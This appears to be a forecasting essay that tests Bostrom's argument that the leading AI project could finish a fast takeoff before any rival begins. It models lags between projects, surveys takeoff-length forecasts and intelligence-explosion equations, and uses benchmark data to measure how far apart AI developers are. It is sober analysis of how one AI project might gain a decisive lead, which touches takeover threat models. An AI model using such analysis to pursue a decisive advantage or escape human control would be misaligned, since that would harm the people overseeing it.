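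A correlation can also be negative. If two projects compete for the same few engineers, hiring that speeds up one delays the other, and the gap widens. At ρ = −0.5, the two-project gap would grow from 26 months to about 31. The effect is smaller with five projects because the correlation shared by every pair cannot be lower than −0.25. At that limit, their gap would grow only from about 15 months to 17.

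Adjusting Bostrom's lags for correlation risks counting it twice. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability* (2026) proves that the expected variance within one equally correlated group is 1 − ρ times the full variance. The spread observed within a race therefore already leaves out whatever moved all the contestants together. Bostrom's lags are gaps within races, so they already reflect the correlation between the two superpowers. Shortening them is justified only if AI projects are more correlated than the superpowers were. If the superpowers' correlation was 0.5 and that of AI projects is 0.9, the right factor is √(0.1/0.5), or about 0.45. Five projects would then have an expected gap of nearly seven months, rather than the just under five months that results from counting the correlation twice.

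The formula assumes bell curves, so two projects almost never finish on exactly the same day unless ρ is 1. But a single event, such as someone publishing the missing idea, might bring two projects to the human baseline together. If that happens in one race out of ten, the chance of no overlap can't exceed 90 percent, even if the takeoff lasts only an hour. I think this is the most serious threat to the confident version of the argument. Even a long average lag can't rule it out, because nine races with long lags and one tie still have a long average lag.

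### When nobody knows how long the takeoff will be

So far T has been a known number, but nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. The remedy is to work out the chance of no overlap for each possible length, weight each by how likely that length is, and add up the results. (It is tempting to estimate the average length first and calculate the chance once. This usually gives a different answer, sometimes a very different one.)

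Suppose someone thinks that takeoff lengths of one week, one year and five years are equally likely. The exponential curve for two projects gives chances of 99, 63 and 10 percent, which average to 57 percent. Putting the average length, about two years, into the formula gives only 39 percent. This figure is too low because the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so short takeoffs raise the average chance more than long ones lower it.

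The shortcut can also overstate the chance of no overlap. If every lag is exactly two years and the takeoff is equally likely to last one month or three years, the average takeoff is about a year and a half. That is shorter than the lag, so the shortcut gives a 100 percent chance of no overlap. The true chance is 50 percent, because a three-year takeoff would outlast the lag.

The overall chance of no overlap can come almost entirely from one possible takeoff length. Someone who gives a 10 percent probability to a one-week takeoff and 90 percent to a ten-year one should put the chance of no overlap at about 11 percent, nearly all of it from the one-week case. If they then learned that the leader had finished before any rival began, they should conclude that the takeoff had very probably been fast.

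Averaging over T alone also assumes that takeoff length and lag are unrelated, but whatever makes AI progress faster could well shorten both. Suppose the takeoff lasts either one month or six, and the lag is either three months or twelve, with even odds on each. If they are unrelated, the leader finishes alone in three of the four equally likely combinations, or 75 percent of the time. If short takeoffs always go with short lags, the leader always finishes alone. If short takeoffs always go with long lags, the chance is 50 percent, because a six-month takeoff then always comes with a three-month lag.

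### How long the takeoff can be

One can turn the question round and ask how long a takeoff could last before the chance of no overlap drops to a given level. Taking 95 percent as a fair reading of "almost certainly", and assuming independent projects with the Cold War scale, the limits are:

| Finishing times | Projects | Takeoff length at a 95% chance | Takeoff length at an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
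| Normal | 2 | 61 days | 22 months |
| Normal | 5 | 30 days | 12 months |
| Exponential | 2 | 40 days | 18 months |
| Exponential | 5 | 10 days | 4 months |

A takeoff of a few days is within the 95 percent limit in every row, so Bostrom's conclusion is robust for takeoffs that short, apart from the possibility of a dead heat. The conclusion is less secure for takeoffs of several weeks. A four-week takeoff is within the limit with two projects under either curve, and barely within it with five under the bell curve. With five projects under the exponential, it exceeds the limit, and the chance of no overlap is 87 percent.

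For takeoffs lasting from a few months to a couple of years, the answer depends on the number of serious rivals, the shape of the curve and the correlation, none of which anyone knows well. Bostrom's "could easily go either way" is about right for that range, and a confident claim in either direction would need better evidence than six old lags. The answer is more certain for slow takeoffs, since even with only two projects and exponential times, a ten-year takeoff has about a 1 percent chance of no overlap.

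All the limits in the table are proportional to the lags. If two AI projects were on average three months apart instead of 25.7, the 95 percent limits would fall to between one and seven days. A three-week takeoff, which is fast by Bostrom's definition, would then no longer be almost certain to finish before a rival's began.

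## How long might an AI takeoff last?

If AI projects are as far apart as the Cold War rivals were, a takeoff would have to last only a few weeks, or two months at most, for the leader to be almost certain of finishing before any rival began its own. Most forecasts since 2023 are for a takeoff lasting several months to several years. They are hard to compare because hardly any two measure takeoff between the same milestones, and none uses exactly the milestones in Bostrom's definition.

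### Forecasts and their clocks

In 2014, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff, lasting anywhere from minutes to years, was more likely than a slow one. This was partly because he thought further improvements might not get harder quickly enough to offset the extra design effort a system would supply once it was driving most of its own improvement.

Tom Davidson, who works on AI forecasting, gave a narrower estimate in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He put about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it, and up to a year more between that and superintelligence. Only the second period resembles Bostrom's takeoff. AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive work may be useless at the rest, so most of the three years would probably pass before Bostrom's takeoff began. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI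 researcher, measured a period closer to Bostrom's in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and put about a year between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Forethought, a research group that Davidson later joined, has published estimates with two other end points. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. That includes new medicines, weapons and machines, which people have to test and build, so the period could continue long after the leading system had passed strong superintelligence. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider only progress in AI, counting from when AI systems do all AI research. They give a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years' worth of AI progress then arrives in under a year, and about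 20 percent that more than ten years' worth does. In a discussion of the work, one of the two granted that the ultimate limits of software are much less certain than their simulations allow, which would make very large jumps more likely. Nobody knows how many years' worth of progress separate an ordinary adult from strong superintelligence, so these figures don't convert directly into a takeoff length.

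The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland helped to write. They measure the time from the Automated Coder, a system that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff, to a system whose advantage over the best humans in virtually every cognitive task is twice the best humans' advantage over the median professional. Lifland gives a 30 percent chance that this takes less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it takes less than three. With his own parameter values, the model gives 26 and 43 percent. He raised both numbers largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo considers it the best existing model of the process, but trusts it less on the speed of takeoff than on when AI will arrive.

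This forecast starts and ends at different points from Bostrom's. It may start before the human baseline, because a system could replace every programmer and still be very bad at other tasks, such as planning a wedding. It may also end too early, because a machine well ahead of the best humans may not match humanity's combined abilities. The early start would make the forecast too long for our purposes and the early end would make it too short, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

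The group's latest revision, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lowers the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs. In the earlier forecasting model, each software improvement took effect at once, but a developer usually has to train a new AI model to benefit from one. Halstead also sets a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks. He counts the takeoff as complete when AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is an earlier endpoint than Lifland's. All these forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause would make the takeoff longer than forecast.

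### The feedback loop in numbers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out how quickly progress could accelerate after AI takes over all AI research. The group has more than twenty members, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

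dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, better software is equivalent to having more researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so if λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

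With the central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality raises its growth rate by about 31 percent, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months. By then progress is at least ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. The calculation gives the speed of progress, but not the date when any system would reach the level of ability that counts as strong superintelligence.

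In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same equation but let the software improve continuously. Growth then speeds up within each doubling as well as from one to the next, so the first doubling takes 3.94 months instead of 4.5, and software quality becomes infinite after 16.65 months. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the equation breaks down, because real progress must eventually slow as it nears physical limits. The date is still informative because most of the growth happens just before it. Solving the equation shows that progress reaches ten times its starting pace after 15 months and a hundred times after 16.5.

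Li and colleagues then replace the smooth growth with separate ideas that arrive at random. Each idea multiplies software quality by the same factor, and the better the software already is, the sooner the next idea is likely to come. The finishing date now depends on luck, and much more so if progress consists of a few large ideas:

| Effect of each idea on software quality | Average finish | Range covering 90 percent of outcomes | Chance of finishing within a year |
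|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent better | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
| 10 percent better | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Most of the spread comes from the wait for the first few ideas, while research is still slow. If every idea makes the software ten times better, the first one alone takes about 15 months on average. Observers could not narrow the forecast much as the end approached, because the uncertainty would shrink only in proportion to the time remaining. If each idea doubles the quality of the software, luck alone would typically make two identical projects that started on the same day finish seven or eight months apart. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and nobody has measured how much a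 typical idea improves AI software.

Progress speeds up only if the ratio λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call r, is above 1. Below that, it fades as ideas get harder to find. They take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three, the 90 percent range includes values below 1. With β held at 1.01, progress in the smooth equation reaches a tenfold pace after 29 months if r is 1.2 and after about six months if r is 1.9.

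The estimates of r could be too high or too low. They come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. But most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, and including these would raise r. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

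The AI Futures Project gets a less explosive result from a model that focuses on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model estimates how long AI's speed-up of research takes to double. If only taste improves after full automation, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last in the median case, though doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations. In the slower cases, growth in computing power can still sustain the takeoff, but the takeoff lasts longer.

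### Computing power, training runs and factories

Labour would be plentiful once AI could do the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work, so the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But they would have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments.

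This matters more if experiments must be large. If researchers can test ideas on small models, millions of them can do so at once. If tests must use models at a fixed fraction of the scale of the largest ones, each test needs more computing power as the largest models grow, and a company with a fixed stock of computers can run fewer of them. In that case, according to work by Whitfill and Wu that Chan and colleagues cite, software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they would reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size but make the largest models bigger in the same proportion. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, but there is too little data to tell how far this will work.

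The time needed to train a model limits how short a takeoff can be. A large training run can currently take three months or more, and a discovery does not improve the AI workforce until someone has trained a model that uses it. When Li and colleagues add any fixed delay of this kind to their equation, software quality never becomes infinite. It still grows faster than exponentially, and with a three-month delay the number of doublings itself eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Without a delay, software takes 15 months to become about 360 times better, the point at which it reaches a tenfold pace. Solving the equation numerically with the delay gives about 30 months for the same improvement.

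The delayed equation probably makes takeoff too slow, because it assumes that every improvement has to wait for a new training run. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly after its main run, and better algorithms should let them reach a given ability with less training. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it is unclear how far either can go. The need for data could also slow progress. AI can test a new algorithm repeatedly on a computer, but advances in biology may have to wait for cells to grow.

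In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish the feedback loop in software from the loops in chip technology and chip production. Developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Hardware can therefore contribute little to a takeoff that lasts a few weeks. It matters more if software progress stalls, because new chips could then restart it. Halstead thinks takeoffs of five years or more would be quite unlikely if AI also automated hardware research. Hardware automation is therefore mainly a reason to think a very long takeoff is less likely.

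### Has AI already sped up AI research?

AI systems do a rapidly growing share of the work at the leading companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 percent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. These figures don't measure how much faster the work is going, since a company could automate all its programming and still progress only slightly faster if something else was limiting its progress.

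Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary widely. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. It considers these numbers too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff put the factor at 4 on average in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, but their estimates are probably biased upward. Kokotajlo settles on 2 in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and thinks the Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. He expects the extra speed from AI to double every five months.

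Coding is only part of AI research, and the whole process has accelerated less. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), look for a stricter threshold, at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or training compute. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that productivity gains have not yet reached that threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close.

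AI capabilities have grown faster since 2024. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled roughly every seven months at first and has since doubled about every three. This could be an early sign of the feedback loop, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it was more likely due to AI companies using much more computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. They cannot keep increasing that computing power at the same rate. More direct evidence comes from P-Zero Research's preliminary results, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves.

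Even a large speed-up today would not make the takeoff very short. In the smooth equation with central values, the time from full automation to the end of the takeoff is about 3.7 times the initial doubling time of software quality. If AI had already cut that doubling time from 4.5 months to 2.25, the takeoff would still last about eight months. To finish in a week, software quality would have to be doubling every two days at the point of full automation.

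### Which forecasts are short enough?

The estimates fall almost entirely into the range of months and years:

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI can do 20% of cognitive work | AI can do all of it, then superintelligence | about 3 years, then up to 1 more |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | human-level AI | superintelligence | about 1 year |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | AI research effort rivals human research | a century's worth of technology | under 10 years |
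| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research | three more years' worth of AI progress | about 60% chance of under 1 year |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | AI does all coding | AI far above the best humans | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research | tenfold pace of progress | about 17 months |
| Li and colleagues, doubling-sized ideas | AI does all AI research | equation breaks down | 9.7 to 31.9 months |

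None of the central estimates is as short as days or weeks. Some of Lifland's 30 percent may cover takeoffs that short, but the forecast doesn't distinguish a three-week takeoff from an eleven-month one.

I think the best argument for a takeoff of weeks is that Bostrom measures it from the human baseline, which might come after progress has already sped up. The baseline requires a machine to match an adult in every intellectual area, while Chan and colleagues expect that AI may take over AI research before most other work. If progress were already ten times as fast when a machine reached the baseline, the rest of the takeoff would last about seven weeks in the smooth equation, and if it were a hundred times as fast, five days. But the equation allows no time for training, so the argument would work only if systems could improve by other means or train in far less than three months. The takeoff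 would also have to be compared with the lag between rivals reaching the baseline, which could differ from the lag between them in automating research.

Chan and colleagues give no figure for the current gap between developers. They warn that a state could turn "a modest lead" in military research into a decisive one during an intelligence explosion. But they also say the spread of the technology might help preserve checks on power.

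Lifland's forecast allows a rough test of the simple argument, assuming AI rivals are as far apart as the Cold War ones were. Suppose that takeoffs in his under-a-year group last six months, those between one and three years last two years, and the rest last five. With two projects and the exponential curve, the leader would then finish before its rival started about 39 percent of the time. If every takeoff in the first group lasted just a week, the chance would rise only to about 45 percent.

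## How far apart are the leading AI developers?

In Bostrom's Cold War examples, rivals were about two years apart on average. The leading AI companies are now about two months apart, judging by the public test scores and release dates of their models. A takeoff of a few days would usually fit into a two-month gap, but one lasting a year would not. The gap between the systems that companies use in-house could be longer or shorter.

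### One score for many tests

AI developers measure their models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. No single benchmark is useful for long, because the best models reach the top of most of them within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if enough other models took both. On this index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents about 26 days of progress.

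OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 126.2, on 14 March 2023. No other company beat that until 29 February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5. OpenAI's lead had lasted 11.6 months, and no company has led for as long since. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 after 3.4 months, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry.

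These figures are upper limits on the lag, because a rival can match an old score without setting a new record. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and then set three more records with its own models, so no rival held the record until Gemini 3 Pro came out 216 days after o3. But xAI's Grok 4 had come within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, so 84 days is the better figure for the lag L.

| Leading model | Released | Until a rival set a higher record | Until a rival came within one point |
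|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 352 days | 352 days |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 104 days | 69 days |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 216 days | 84 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 103 days | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 23 days | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 180 days | 56 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 47 days | 47 days |
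| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 2 days | 2 days |

The last column treats a difference of one point as a tie, as Epoch AI does when it compares countries. This is sensible because the 90 percent interval around a recent score usually extends two or three points either way. The order of two close models can also change when Epoch adds benchmarks. In Epoch's July 2026 scores, Fable 5 had 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3, but by September Fable 5 was slightly ahead. On the July scores, Fable 5 never took the lead, and GPT-5.5 Pro's record would have stood against rivals for 131 days instead of 47. Counting ties avoids that jump, although it can shorten a lag by several weeks.

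Fourteen models set a new record between September 2024 and September 2026. A rival came within one point of each after a median of 52 days and an average of 54. Fable 5's lag counts as zero because GPT-5.5 Pro was already within a point of it on the day it came out. The longest lag was 130 days. There is no clear trend, though the two shortest lags are the two most recent. The fourteen cases overlap somewhat, since Grok 4 caught up with both o3 and its successor o3-pro on the same day.

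The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a similar number for a different quantity, the time a model stays in first place. It reports that the top spot changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. In many of those changes, a company replaced its own model. Seven of the 12 changes from September 2024 to June 2026 were from one OpenAI model to another, which shows how often OpenAI releases models but little about how close its rivals were.

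The most striking case is from September 2026, when Astra came out two days after Fable 5.1. OpenAI could not have built Astra in two days, so both companies must have been nearly ready at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union were before the first human spaceflights.

### Models that anyone can download

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use the models over the internet. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough computers can run and modify their models.

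In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Epoch researchers Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, slightly longer than Epoch's October 2025 estimate of three months. They put the average gap in score at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The two numbers are hard to reconcile. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, and GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5. Applying Epoch's method for comparing countries to its September scores gives an average lag of about six months for January to May 2026. Some of the difference may come from when one measures the lag. It is shortest on the day a new open model appears and grows until the next one, so an average over release days is shorter than an average over all days. Four months is probably at the low end.

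The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks without help. One of these networks takes 32 steps to break into, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released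 nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on that test was therefore longer than seven months, so the headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes V4-Pro.

AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the narrower gap does not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. A later estimate suggests that the gap has not kept shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the gap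 widened. AISI puts the gap in general AI abilities at four to eight months, based on data from other organisations.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, one attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A follower months behind in ability might therefore be able to run more copies of its system for the same money.

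### The United States and China

Every model that has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Epoch measures the gap between American and Chinese models each day as the time since the best American score was at most one point above the current best Chinese score. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

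The comparison between Chinese and American models mostly involves the same models as the comparison between open and closed ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open and the best American ones closed.

The gap appears slightly smaller in more recent scores. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, on 16 July 2026. The best American score was 156.2 from 5 February and rose to 158.6 on 5 March, so American models passed Kimi K3's level between 4.4 and 5.3 months before its release. Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model on 1 September, and by then the gap had grown to about six months.

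The time Chinese developers took to beat a particular American model is another measure of the gap, and is more relevant to the argument. They took eight months to beat GPT-5, six to beat Gemini 3 Pro, seven to beat GPT-5.2 Pro and just over five to beat GPT-5.3 Codex.

By Epoch's method, the best released models of three American companies (Google, xAI and Meta) and three Chinese ones (Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek) were six to seven months behind those of the two leaders on 1 September 2026. Google's best was one of its smaller "Flash" models, so the company may have had a stronger one it hadn't released. The ranking does change, however. Google held the record twice in 2025, and xAI was the first to catch up with o3.

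### Release dates and what they hide

A takeoff would begin inside a company, on a system that the public might never have seen. So the lag that matters is between the dates on which two companies develop a system, and everything above measures the dates on which they release one. The two are related by how long each company holds its model back:

release lag = development lag + (follower's holding time − leader's holding time)

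If both companies wait equally long, the two lags are the same. Suppose, however, that Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 six weeks before releasing it and OpenAI had finished Astra ten weeks before. OpenAI would then have been 26 days ahead in development, even though it released its model two days later. (Nobody outside the companies knows the real holding times.)

The o3 model shows how large the effect can be. According to Epoch's records, OpenAI published o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025 and held it for 16 days, until o3 came out. But OpenAI had already shown o3 in December, so Google may never have been ahead in development. It is hard to be sure, because OpenAI could have improved o3 before releasing it.

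A company may also delay a release for safety reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), selected partners had already been using the model to find and fix bugs, but it was not yet available to the public. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which it described as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. So Anthropic had a model of roughly that class more than a month before Fable 5 appeared on Epoch's index. Anthropic seemed to be behind for 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro came out in late April, but it may have been level or ahead.

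Safety measures can affect the scores as well as the dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a later model, reports most results with safeguards on. If the safeguards make a model refuse some tasks, its public score may be lower than the score the company's own researchers can get from it.

No one seems to have published a measurement of the gap between companies' internal models. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use systems that automate research internally, so a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing any sign of it. Companies' public statements are hard to compare and can't be used to calculate a lag. Anthropic reports the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision, OpenAI says that AI assists practically all parts of the company, and Google says that it uses AI in almost all work that involves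 writing code. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports, which might eventually make it possible to calculate the lag.

### Ahead at what?

Even someone who knew exactly what each developer's internal models could do would have to decide which ability to compare. The takeoff forecasts depend mostly on how well AI can do AI research, and a general capability index may be a poor measure of that.

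The ranking of Astra and Fable 5.1, for example, depends on the index. Astra leads on Epoch's general index and on its mathematics index, where it set a record of 170, but Fable 5.1 leads on the software engineering index by 167 to 164. Software engineering is a large part of AI research, so Anthropic may still have had the better model for AI research after Astra came out, in which case OpenAI's lag was more than two days. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found the two tied on both its overall index and its index of coding agents.

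There may also be abilities that hardly any benchmark measures. In July 2026 Epoch introduced a test of whether models learn from their mistakes when they repeatedly play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. It found little evidence that they do. Reaching the human baseline presumably requires learning from experience, so all the leading companies might still be missing something they need. If one of them found it first, its lead at the baseline could be quite different from its lead on the index.

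### Setting the lags against the takeoff forecasts

The lag between companies is the right comparison for takeoff length, because the argument depends on the nearest follower of any kind. The table below shows how many of the fourteen recent lags were longer than a given takeoff. The last column uses the same exponential curve as before, with an average of 54 days instead of 25.7 months.

| Takeoff length | Recent lags longer than this | Exponential curve |
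|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12 of 14 | 95% |
| 1 week | 12 of 14 | 88% |
| 1 month | 9 of 14 | 57% |
| 3 months | 2 of 14 | 18% |
| 6 months | 0 of 14 | 3% |
| 1 year | 0 of 14 | 0.1% |

A takeoff of a few days would probably still finish before a rival began, but Bostrom's "almost certainly" now looks too strong. In two of the fourteen cases, the follower caught up within two days, and a long average lag can conceal such near ties. Even if one ignores them and relies on the curve, a takeoff would have to finish in under three days for a 95 percent chance of no overlap, whereas 40 days was short enough using the Cold War average.

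The conclusion fails for the takeoff lengths that most forecasters expect. Under Lifland's forecast, the leader would have about a 39 percent chance of finishing before any rival starts if lags were as long as those in the Cold War, but only about a 1 percent chance with an average lag of 54 days. That 1 percent rises to 26 percent if every takeoff that he expects to last less than a year lasts only a week, so nearly all of the remaining chance depends on very fast takeoffs.

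Holding times could change these numbers, but only extreme ones would reverse the result. For a one-year takeoff to have even odds of finishing before a rival's began, the average development lag would have to be about 17 months, nearly ten times the release lag. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held the record at some point since 2025, and it is hard to see how they could keep overtaking each other in public if one were secretly more than a year ahead. Hidden differences of a month or two are much more plausible, and would matter a great deal for a takeoff lasting a few weeks.

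If the American companies stop being separate projects, for example because the government merges them, the relevant lag is the one between countries. The nearest follower would then be Chinese and perhaps five to eight months behind. A three-month takeoff would probably finish before the follower's began, whereas among today's companies it probably would not. A one-year takeoff would probably still overlap with the follower's. Chan and colleagues' central values imply 17 months between full automation of AI research and a tenfold pace of progress, which is longer than even the 14-month gap of May 2024.

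## Does the leader's advantage grow or shrink as progress speeds up?

Most forecasts put the length of a takeoff at months or years, and the leading companies are only about two months apart, so rival takeoffs would probably overlap. Bostrom added a second step to his argument for this case. The rivals might still be far from equal, because progress near the end of a takeoff may be so fast that a lag of a few months separates two very different systems. But faster progress could also help the follower, which would need less time to make the same advances. The effect on the leader's advantage depends largely on whether each project speeds up separately or all of them speed up at once.

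### A slow start and a fast finish

In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts one year and the leader is six months ahead, so the two takeoffs overlap for six months. A project takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes in month 12, the follower, which started in month 6, still has three months of mostly human-driven work to do before it reaches its own crossover in month 15.

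The general condition is easy to derive. Call the time from the baseline to the crossover T₁ and the time from the crossover to the end T₂. The leader finishes at T₁ + T₂, and the follower reaches its crossover at L + T₁. The leader finishes first if

T₁ + T₂ < L + T₁, which simplifies to L > T₂

The time before the crossover doesn't affect this result. If it were nine years instead of nine months, the leader would still finish three months before the follower's crossover. The lag only has to be longer than the final stretch, after the crossover. This is a much easier condition to meet than the original one, which required the lag to be longer than the whole takeoff. With the recent average lag of 54 days and the exponential curve, the chance that the lag is long enough is about 18 percent for a final stretch of three months, compared with 0.1 percent for the whole year.

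The calculation assumes both projects need the same time to reach the crossover. A follower that learned enough from the leader to do it in six months instead of nine would reach the crossover on the day the leader finished.

Takeoff forecasts don't usually give a date for the crossover, so T₂ is hard to estimate. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), works through an illustrative 18-month takeoff with a similar shape, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. On an index of capability from 0 to 1, the leader takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and about three more to reach the end. If the crossover came at the halfway point, a six-month lag would satisfy Bostrom's condition but a two-month lag would not.

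### What a month is worth at the end

The crossover is a convenient marker, but a follower could pass it and still be hopelessly behind. Bostrom gives a simple growth model that shows how far apart two projects could get. Until the crossover, people supply a constant amount of effort, c, and the system's capability, I, doubles every 18 months. From the crossover on, the system adds effort of its own, equal to its capability. Bostrom also supposes that each improvement gets easier to find as capability rises, so that

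dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover the system contributes as much as the people do, so I equals c. Solving the equation from there gives

I/(c + I) = 0.5 × 2^(t/18)

where t is the number of months since the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capability reaches a thousand times its crossover level just before month 18, when it becomes infinite and the equation breaks down. Most of that growth happens at the very end. The leader needs over 15 months to become ten times as capable as it was at the crossover, and then only about a week to go from a hundred times to a thousand.

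An identical follower moves along the same curve, but later. The table compares the two projects when the leader reaches the crossover and again when it reaches a thousand times that level.

| Lag | Leader's advantage at its crossover | Follower's level when the leader is at 1,000 | Leader's advantage then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% | about 440 | 2.3 times |
| 1 week | 0.9% | about 100 | 10 times |
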